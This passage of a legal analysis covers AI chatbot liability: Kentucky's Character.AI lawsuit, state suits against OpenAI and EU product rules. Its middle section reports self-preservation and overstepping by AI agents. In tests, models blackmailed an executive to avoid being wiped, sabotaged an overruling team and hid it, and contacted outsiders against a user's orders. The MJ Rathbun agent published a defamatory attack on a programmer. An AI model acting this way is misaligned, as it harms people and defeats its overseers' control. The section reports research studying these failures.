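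That rule could matter here because people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts by March 2025, including over 2.1 million with a stated age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports these figures from Kentucky's description of the company's records.

The message about starving was abusive, and anyone who followed its advice could have become seriously ill. It almost completely contradicts the website's statement that the product should never produce harmful responses. That statement mattered because a parent might well have relied on it when deciding to let a child use the product.

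Character Technologies could answer that "should never" describes a goal. The list of forbidden content also bans buying illegal drugs and infringing copyright, so it reads as much like rules for users as a description of what the chatbots do. Courts usually treat vague praise such as "we take safety seriously" as *puffery*, sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on. Kentucky also cites a February 2024 copy of the web page, but the message dates from 2025, so it would need to show that the company was still making the same promise in 2025.

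A claim that the company withheld information avoids some of these problems. Kentucky alleges that the company never told consumers that its chatbots would encourage self-harm or eating disorders, although it had information about such risks that parents lacked. A company that describes how safe its product is but omits known failures can mislead people even if every sentence is true. To win on this claim, Kentucky would have to prove what the company knew before the user received the message.

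### Unfairness: injury, avoidance and benefit

A practice can be unfair even if the company never lied about it. The Federal Trade Commission Act allows the Commission to call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

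**Injury.** Going without food for a week or two can be dangerous, especially for someone with an eating disorder. The law covers *likely* injury, so a regulator does not need to show that the user was harmed. This is a large advantage over a negligence claim, which requires harm that has already happened. The advantage is smaller when a message causes only fear. Under the Commission's 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, though it may be in extreme cases, such as harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. A chatbot that repeatedly told a user it was coming for them would be closer to those calls than one that insulted a user once.

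Whether the user could have avoided the harm depends on whether they had a fair chance to see the message coming, since they could only close the app after reading it. Someone who picked a friendly character probably did not, while someone who wrote instructions for a bullying diet coach had a much better chance. This is why the missing circumstances of this chat are so important.

**Benefit.** Character.AI gives millions of people entertainment and company, but the harm should be weighed against the benefits of the particular practice that caused it. If that practice is displaying replies without an adequate check for advice to starve, the benefits are lower costs and fewer wrongly blocked stories. A writer may want a scene in which one character torments another about her weight, so the filter should be careful, and perhaps distinguish fiction from a user describing their own body. But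 that hardly justifies showing the advice to someone who seems to be writing sincerely about themselves.

On the facts that Kentucky alleges, the message seems to meet the federal test unless the user set out to create an abusive character. Kentucky's own statute is harder for the state to meet, because it defines "unfair" as "unconscionable". A judge who read that word strictly could require worse conduct than providing a poor filter. To cover both readings, the complaint calls the company's conduct unconscionable and also alleges harm that consumers could not avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

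### The company's answer

When Kentucky sued, Character Technologies told a reporter that it was reviewing the allegations and that its users' safety was its "highest priority". Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for under-18s in the United States. The company added that it had been talking to Coleman's office for months and was disappointed that he had chosen to sue.

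Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors took effect in November 2025, after the messages that Kentucky quotes. The ban may reduce the need for an injunction, but it cannot excuse what happened earlier. Kentucky also alleges that children can get around it by giving a false birthdate. The ban does not protect adults, who can also have eating disorders.

A company that sells role-play could also argue that a fictional character's lines are not promises about the product. This would defeat a claim that a character's insult was itself a false advertisement, but Kentucky's claim concerns what the company said about its characters in its own name. The defence is also weak when a character makes a factual claim that a user may rely on. Bot Mutiny reports that Pennsylvania's medical board brought a case in May 2026 over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. Character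 Technologies puts a disclaimer in its chats, but the complaint alleges that characters contradict it by insisting they are real.

Deception claims are also easier to defend under the First Amendment, which does not protect misleading advertising. A court can therefore judge the company's statements about safety without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech, a question Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*. That question is harder to avoid with the unfairness claim, which is based on what the chatbots wrote.

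### Penalties, injunctions and a bankrupt defendant

Kentucky is seeking up to $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law, repayment of the company's unlawful gains, the state's legal costs and a permanent injunction. To get the $2,000 penalties, the state must show that the company acted wilfully, but not that the chatbot wanted to hurt the user. An injunction does not require proof of wilfulness.

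The size of the penalty depends mostly on what counts as one violation. Coleman says tens of thousands of Kentuckians use Character.AI, including thousands of minors. The user numbers in this table are assumptions that fit his description.

| One violation for each | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Set of safety claims in the complaint | 6 | $12,000 |
| Kentucky user under 18 | 3,000 | $6 million |
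| Kentucky user | 20,000 | $40 million |

The lowest figure would not deter a large company, and the highest might be out of proportion to the harm, since most users probably never received an abusive message. A court would also have to find that each violation was wilful.

An injunction could do more for future users. Each breach of one can cost up to $25,000. But Kentucky mostly asks the court to forbid further unfair and deceptive practices, which are already illegal. An order would be easier to enforce if it required specific steps, such as checking replies for encouragement of self-harm before displaying them, and having a person read reports like the email of March 2025 within a fixed time.

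Collecting a penalty became harder on 12 October 2026, when Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's own notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), says it will wind down the platform if it finds no buyer willing to keep the platform running. American bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a suit like Kentucky's and obtain an injunction, but the state must collect any money it wins through the bankruptcy process. Kentucky also sued Shazeer and De Freitas personally, and the company's bankruptcy does not normally protect them.

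Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general notified the bankruptcy court of the protections they wanted in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. Bot Mutiny lists the states' conditions, which include better age checks, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The states also want users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale. Deletion would protect users' privacy, but it could also remove evidence for a user who plans to sue over a frightening message, unless they save a copy first.

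### Florida, eight other lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

States have since sued OpenAI too. Florida did so in June 2026, and a group of state suits followed on 14 October (Moen, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, 2026). Eight attorneys general filed the October suits, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). These remedies are much the same as Kentucky's. Unlike Character.AI's chatbots, ChatGPT usually answers as the company's assistant rather than as a character, so OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that a harmful reply was only fiction. OpenAI is also better able to pay than a bankrupt start-up.

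In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test, monitor and make money from companion chatbots. Such orders collect information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In May 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reported that state attorneys general had moved from inquiries to enforcement, but it still described the federal activity as inquiries. It is unclear whether the orders have led to a case against any of the seven companies.

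The inquiry could still be useful because the Commission can demand internal figures on harmful replies, which neither Google nor Tencent gave when their chatbots sent users abusive replies. But the Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way to win money for consumers directly in court.

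### What the frightened user can recover

Any penalties Kentucky wins would go to the state, not to the person whom the chatbot called a whale. The complaint also mentions restitution, but for users that might mean only a refund of subscription fees. Its main request for repayment is that the company's gains go to the state or wherever the court directs, which guarantees users nothing.

Some of these laws let consumers sue on their own behalf. The Federal Trade Commission Act does not, and Kentucky's statute allows it only for people who bought or leased something and lost money or property as a result. A person who used the free version of Character.AI and suffered only distress would have no claim under Kentucky's statute, though a subscriber might recover the fee.

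Massachusetts's consumer-protection law lets people sue a business that has injured them. In *Haddad v. Gonzalez* (1991), the state's highest court allowed a tenant to recover damages for severe emotional distress caused by a landlord. A Character.AI user in Massachusetts might therefore have a claim over a message when a user in Kentucky would not.

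## An AI agent's public attack on a programmer, and blackmail in tests

Consumer-protection law mostly helps customers, but an AI system can also harm people who have never used it. The risk is greater with an *agent*, an AI system that acts with little human supervision, for example by sending emails or publishing posts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The year before, researchers had found that many AI models would blackmail a fictional executive in tests, so the people and companies behind such agents may have had some warning.

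### The blackmail tests of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, often attempted blackmail in a staged scenario. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post named after the company's follow-up study, notes that Anthropic then tested 16 models and found that the problem was not unique to its own. The main scenario worked like this:

1. The researchers gave the model control of an email account at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and told it that its main goal was to serve American interests.
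2. Emails in the account revealed that the company was changing direction and that an executive named Kyle planned to wipe the agent that afternoon.
3. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.
4. A colleague had already objected to the plan and failed to stop it.
5. The researchers let the model decide what to do next. Nobody told it to threaten anyone.

One model wrote to Kyle that his wife and the board would hear about the affair if he went ahead. "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential", it added. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The models sometimes recognised the moral problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces reasoning in which a model noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail", then continued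 because a shutdown would end its ability to pursue its goal.

Anthropic also ran control versions of the scenario to find out which parts mattered. Some models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement system would pursue the same goal, so the threat of replacement could be enough by itself. The models almost never did so when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, so learning about the affair did not by itself cause the blackmail.

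In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that the models were not attempting blackmail just because they recognised a test, although a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour.

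### Was the scenario too contrived to matter?

Critics objected that a real inbox would rarely contain both news of a planned shutdown and the secret that could prevent it. The researchers had also closed off the agent's harmless ways of achieving its goal. Shambaugh later pointed out that Anthropic itself had called such scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

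The objection is right about the numbers. A rate of 96 percent describes how one model responds to one story, and can't be used to estimate how often office software will blackmail people. But the tests still showed what an agent might do in such a situation, much as a crash test shows what happens to a car in a collision without predicting how often drivers will crash.

A second objection is that the models were only playing an evil AI. Anthropic's later research partly supports this. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training did not cover this kind of situation, so the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in fiction might. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which models simulate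 characters.

But explaining the behaviour does not make it harmless. The Next Web (2026) observes that the harm is the same whatever the cause, and a real Kyle would have received the same email.

### What changed in later models

Most of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

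| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22 percent |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15 percent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3 percent |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1 percent |

The last result is the most impressive, because those chats looked nothing like the tests and the training dataset was much smaller. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

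According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on these tests. The score is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the test, than for Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Newer models' training data may also have included accounts of the famous blackmail scenario, which would make it easier for them to recognise.

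Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for new kinds of failure. In one fictional scenario, managers at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The ten other models never did, but many of them openly overrode the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

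These figures are rough. The researchers were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario to particular models, and in 12 of its runs Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the study's statistical method, a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to 16 percent.

In another scenario, GPT-5.5 was running on the laptop of a startup founder who was hiding a payment to himself. In one run it leaked information from his files to a lawyer, then wrote to investors after he had told it to stop. Many people would sympathise with that choice, but the agent still contacted outsiders against its user's instructions, and another agent might do the same when it is wrong about the facts.

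### The rejected code and the attack on Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers were receiving so many poor AI-generated contributions that they began to require a human who could show that they understood each change. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He had written up the task as an exercise for beginners, and the project later decided that the improvement was not worth making.

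The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts. It then posted a link in the project's discussion, telling him to "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

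The agent later published an apology. But the attack stayed online, and the agent went on submitting code to other projects.

The post was an abusive message and also an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into accepting the code by shaming him. Unlike most of the people in the earlier cases, he was a third party who had never used the agent. Will Stancil was in a similar position, but people had asked Grok for the posts about him. Perhaps nobody asked for the post about Shambaugh.

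Shambaugh was not frightened. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he explains that he knew no unhinged person was behind the rant. He had also removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and had time to publish a reply. Someone who thought an obsessive stranger had written the post might have feared for their safety.

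The damage to his reputation is harder to judge. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post rather than his. His estimate is only an impression, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and apologised.

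### The operator and the personality file

Six days after the attack, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog often about its work. Their messages to it were mostly five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied, "you should act more professional".

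The operator also released the agent's personality file, which The Shamblog reproduces. OpenClaw agents read this file, called SOUL.md, at the start of each session and can edit it. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It also contained one rule against being an asshole and leaking private information. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

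The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for those six days. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

Shambaugh has published his own odds on what happened.

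| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instructions or approval | 75 percent |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20 percent |
| There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it | 5 percent |

The best evidence for the first explanation is the agent's activity on GitHub. The Shamblog shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours into that period. The posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and their style differs from the operator's misspelled prose.

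This evidence makes the third explanation unlikely, but it helps much less in choosing between the first two. An operator could have sent a short instruction during those 59 hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. Willison similarly says that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that prompting one to do it is trivial. Most of what is known about the operator's role comes from the operator, who has an obvious reason to play it down. Shambaugh's 75 percent is reasonable as a personal judgment, though someone who trusted the operator less could defend a much lower number.

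Even if the agent acted alone, the operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have made the file more combative through its own edits. OpenClaw's default version includes a line addressed to the agent, "This file is yours to evolve." Some lines in this agent's file contain human-looking mistakes, such as "1st ammendment", but the operator said they did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

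Shambaugh argues that it matters little to the public whether a person ordered the attack or the agent started it, because harassment that takes little effort is dangerous either way. The difference would matter a great deal in a lawsuit. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that their account is more likely than not, and Shambaugh puts the chance that a person ordered, approved or wrote the attack at only 25 percent. On those odds, a claim that a person attacked him deliberately would probably fail. A claim that the operator was careless could still succeed, because it would rest on the operator letting the agent publish without restriction.

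### Blackmail, retaliation or defamation?

In the 2025 tests, the models offered to keep a secret if they were kept running. MJ Rathbun published everything at once, so Shambaugh had nothing to gain by giving in. It did not offer to delete the post if he accepted the code. Such an offer would have been much closer to blackmail. Extortion law would also require a purpose that is hard to attribute to a language model.

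*Retaliation* describes the sequence of events better, because the agent attacked the programmer after the rejection and complained about it. But American law forbids retaliation mostly within particular relationships, as when an employer fires a whistleblower. It gives people no general right to sue over a retaliatory blog post.

Defamation is the most promising claim. Shambaugh would have to prove that the post made a false statement of fact about him, that someone else read it, that it harmed him and that the defendant was at fault. The second element is easy to meet. The law professor Eugene Volokh explains on a Lawfare podcast that "publication" in libel law only means communication to one person other than the target.

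Falsity is harder to prove, because a guess that someone rejected code out of insecurity is usually opinion, at least when readers can see the facts it is based on. Under *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), an opinion can still be defamatory if it implies a fact that can be proved false. The details the agent made up about Shambaugh are therefore a better basis for a defamation claim than its theories about his ego.

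The level of fault Shambaugh would have to prove depends on whether he is a public figure. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, and an operator who never read the post could probably defeat that claim. A private person may need to prove only negligence. Shambaugh was little known outside his field before the attack, and under *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) defendants cannot make someone a public figure by defaming them.

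Defamation has a large advantage over the negligence claims available to a frightened chatbot user because it does not require physical injury. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court included humiliation and mental anguish in the harm for which a private person can recover. Someone an agent insults in public may therefore have a better claim than someone a chatbot privately tells to die.

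### Who along the chain could have prevented it?

*The bot that bit back* (2026), a legal analysis for the Berlin internet-research institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements. It suggests that the second kind may suit cases in which nobody chose the words. Several parties helped create or run the agent that attacked the programmer.

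| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Could Shambaugh find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's instructions, and soon the angry reaction | Review posts, remove the attack, switch the agent off | Not without help |
| Model providers | The general risk, but probably not this agent's full activity | Train models to refuse personal attacks | No, because nobody has named the models |
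| Maker of OpenClaw | That agents could publish and edit their own personality files | Require approval before publication by default | Yes |
| GitHub | Probably nothing before the attack | Remove the post after a complaint | Yes |

**The operator** is the most responsible. Reading a draft that names a real person takes a few minutes, but the operator had specifically told the agent not to ask. The operator's best defense is that nobody could have expected the attack. The personality file was fairly tame, and Shambaugh himself calls the attack the first of its kind.

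That answer does not cover the days after publication, when the agent had reported the reaction to its post. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone wrote a defamatory message about a woman on the toilet wall of a California tavern, and the bartender did not remove it after her husband complained. An appeals court held that a jury could find that the owner had republished the message. An operator who controls a blog and knowingly leaves an attack on it is in much the same position.

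The operator could have deleted the post or stopped the program at any time. A comment from the agent's account wrongly claimed that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note".

**The model providers** are harder to assess because the operator switched between several, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. The switching might have been an innocent privacy measure, but it also weakened any monitoring that relied on seeing the whole pattern, since a request to write about gatekeeping in open-source software looks harmless by itself. The provider whose model wrote the attack may also have the best evidence of whether the operator ordered it, because its logs could include the preceding instructions. Shambaugh would need to learn which company that was before he could ask a court for the logs.

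**The maker of OpenClaw**, Peter Steinberger, is easy to identify. He announced that month that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation, according to Willison. A default that required approval before an agent published anything would have interrupted this attack, and a permanent record of edits would have shown who made the personality file so combative. Users could remove either feature because the software is open source, but many people never change a default, and this operator wanted to do as little as possible. Strict product liability would not help Shambaugh, since the harm was to his reputation.

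**GitHub** hosted the discussion and the agent's account and blog. Section 230 would probably protect it from a defamation claim because it did not help to write the post. It may still be the most useful company for Shambaugh, because its records could help identify the agent's operator. A claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a court to order the site to hand over an email address and connection records. American courts usually require some evidence for the claim first, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on is impossible, which is too pessimistic when a site holds registration details. However, a careful operator could still avoid being identified by using a throwaway email address and a service that masks their location.

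Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and background, but decided not to publish them because he thought a witch hunt would be unproductive. He also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and link them to their operators. Such rules would have helped him more than a new kind of legal claim, because he could not name the operator.

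### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, removes one argument that an operator might try. Civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), the bill's author wrote it out of concern about cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

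The banned argument had already failed in Canada. Air Canada told a tribunal that its website chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant winning with such an argument. Supporters of the bill replied that they did not want to wait decades while companies tried it.

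Business groups worried that courts would read the ban so broadly that they would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The law firm Baker Botts points out that AB 316 covers the whole supply chain, from a model's developer to the business that uses it, but does not create strict liability.

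Under AB 316, a claimant therefore still has to prove every element of their case, including any required state of mind. Shambaugh would have to prove defamation in the usual way. If a claim requires intent, a defendant who says that nobody intended the harm is denying an element of the claim, not blaming the AI.

The banned argument also differs little from the permitted ones. The operator could not argue that the agent did it by itself, but could argue that they had no reason to expect the agent to do it, and a jury might find this just as persuasive. The main effect of the law is to make the defendant discuss their own conduct, including what they knew about the agent and how closely they supervised it.

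Letting defendants blame others could reduce what a victim collects. In California cases based on shared fault, each defendant pays only their own share of *non-economic damages*, such as compensation for distress or an injured reputation. Suppose this rule applied, and a jury valued the harm to Shambaugh at $50,000 and assigned 60 percent of the fault to the operator and 40 percent to an unidentified model provider. He would collect $30,000 from the operator, and nothing more unless he found the provider. The operator could not assign a share to the agent, because an AI system is not a person or entity. Under *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), someone who intentionally harms another person cannot use this rule to reduce what they owe, so Shambaugh could collect the full $50,000 from the operator if he proved that the operator had ordered the attack.

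In autumn 2026 several US senators proposed going further by holding the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable when others misuse the models or the models go out of control, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Do published test results count as notice?

The blackmail study appeared about eight months before the attack on Shambaugh. If the study counts as notice, a defendant would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

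Courts have long used a company's own tests in this way. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford had sold the car without an inexpensive fix, even though its crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable in rear collisions.

The blackmail tests resemble the MJ Rathbun incident less closely than Ford's crash tests resembled real accidents. Ford had crashed its own cars into barriers, and a fuel leak in a test is the same event as a fuel leak on a road. Anthropic's models threatened a fictional man with a secret from his emails to avoid being wiped. MJ Rathbun faced no shutdown, used public information and offered no bargain. In both cases, though, an agent with a goal used personal information against a person who was in its way. This resemblance may be enough in a negligence case, where a defendant usually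 needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

The strength of the argument depends on the defendant. Anthropic knew how its own models had behaved. The makers of the other models in the study could have read the results for theirs, and a court could reasonably expect them to have done so. OpenClaw's maker had not run the tests, but was offering software that gives models the kind of freedom the tests had shown to be risky. The argument is weaker against a hobbyist, because few people read safety research before they install free software. The personality file and the agent's reports would be better evidence of what this operator should have expected.

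Once a company has notice of a problem, whether it was careful depends on how it responded. A provider that retrained its models and measured the improvement can present this as evidence of reasonable care. A provider that kept selling an older model with a high rate of blackmail, without warning customers about using it in agents, would be worse off than if nobody had run the test. A score of zero on the original scenarios is only a partial defence, because Kutasov and colleagues admit that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

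Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would be unfair to a defendant if the jurors reasoned only from hindsight. It would be fairer in a case that arose now, because Lynch and colleagues describe the attack on Shambaugh as a real-world warning sign. They also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro committed similar sabotage when they tested it as an OpenClaw agent facing shutdown. Google and OpenClaw's maintainers can no longer say that the only evidence comes from tests involving a fictional company's email.

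## The European Union's rules on liability without fault

An American frightened by a chatbot usually has to show that a company was careless. In the European Union, people can claim compensation for injuries from a defective product without proving fault. From 9 December 2026, this clearly includes software under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. The new directive makes it much easier to prove that a chatbot was defective, but it does not provide compensation for fear that falls short of an illness.

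### Where and when the rules apply

A directive works mainly through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had draft laws and seven had taken earlier steps. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these states have probably moved since. In Sweden a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but its proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

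Claimants can lose the benefit of the new rights if a member state is late in writing the directive into national law. In *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice held that people cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. If Spain misses the deadline, a Spanish user would have to sue under the older law, though Spanish courts would have to interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible.

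The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December, while the old directive covered those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product placed on the market on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An update brings an old chatbot under the new rules only if it is a *substantial modification*. Unless a product-safety law sets another test, this means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee and that creates or increases a hazard. A new model behind an existing app might qualify, but a routine repair would not. The new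 rules do not cover Hourican's conversations with Ani, which took place in 2025.

### Who is liable, and for what

Software is a product under Article 4 of the directive, and according to the preamble this applies whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service would therefore not defeat a claim under the directive. The rules also cover a free app if a company supplies it as part of its business.

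Information is not a product, and a company could argue that a threatening message is only information. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software produces the text as it runs. The new directive's preamble also holds manufacturers responsible for harm caused by unexpected behaviour if they designed the software to be capable of developing it. The new directive therefore probably covers threatening output, but the Court has not yet decided this. As in *Garcia*, a claim based on a missing safeguard would be safer than one based on what the chatbot wrote.

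Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable, along with the maker of a defective component, such as the language model inside another company's app. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are *jointly and severally* liable, so the claimant can collect the full amount from any one of them. Under the Californian rule, Shambaugh would have collected only the operator's share of a $50,000 award. The European rule would particularly help the user of a companion app whose maker is bankrupt but whose underlying model came from a solvent company.

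The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people supply outside a business, so it might not cover OpenClaw. The only harms it covers are death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data.

### What makes a chatbot defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court asks what the public at large may expect, not what this claimant expected. The court must consider how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, whether the product can keep learning after release, and the needs of its intended users. A company that sells a companion app to lonely people would therefore have to make it safe for them.

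Under the directive, warnings cannot make a dangerous product safe. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not excuse a chatbot that told users to die, whereas the Chinese court counted clear warnings in favour of Liang's chatbot company. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children.

An older or rival product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. The low risk scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the study by Nicholls and colleagues would therefore be useful evidence that a chatbot that reinforced delusions was defective, but they would not be enough to prove it.

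### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Screenshots rarely prove a defect, but Article 9 requires the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The company may have to compile documents that do not yet exist, and a court can order it to present the evidence in an understandable form. That could produce something like the root-cause account that Google never published about Gemini. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from the claimant, such as the rest of the conversation.

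Article 10 then allows a court to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
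| Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. The claimant must always prove the damage, which none of the presumptions covers.

### Defences

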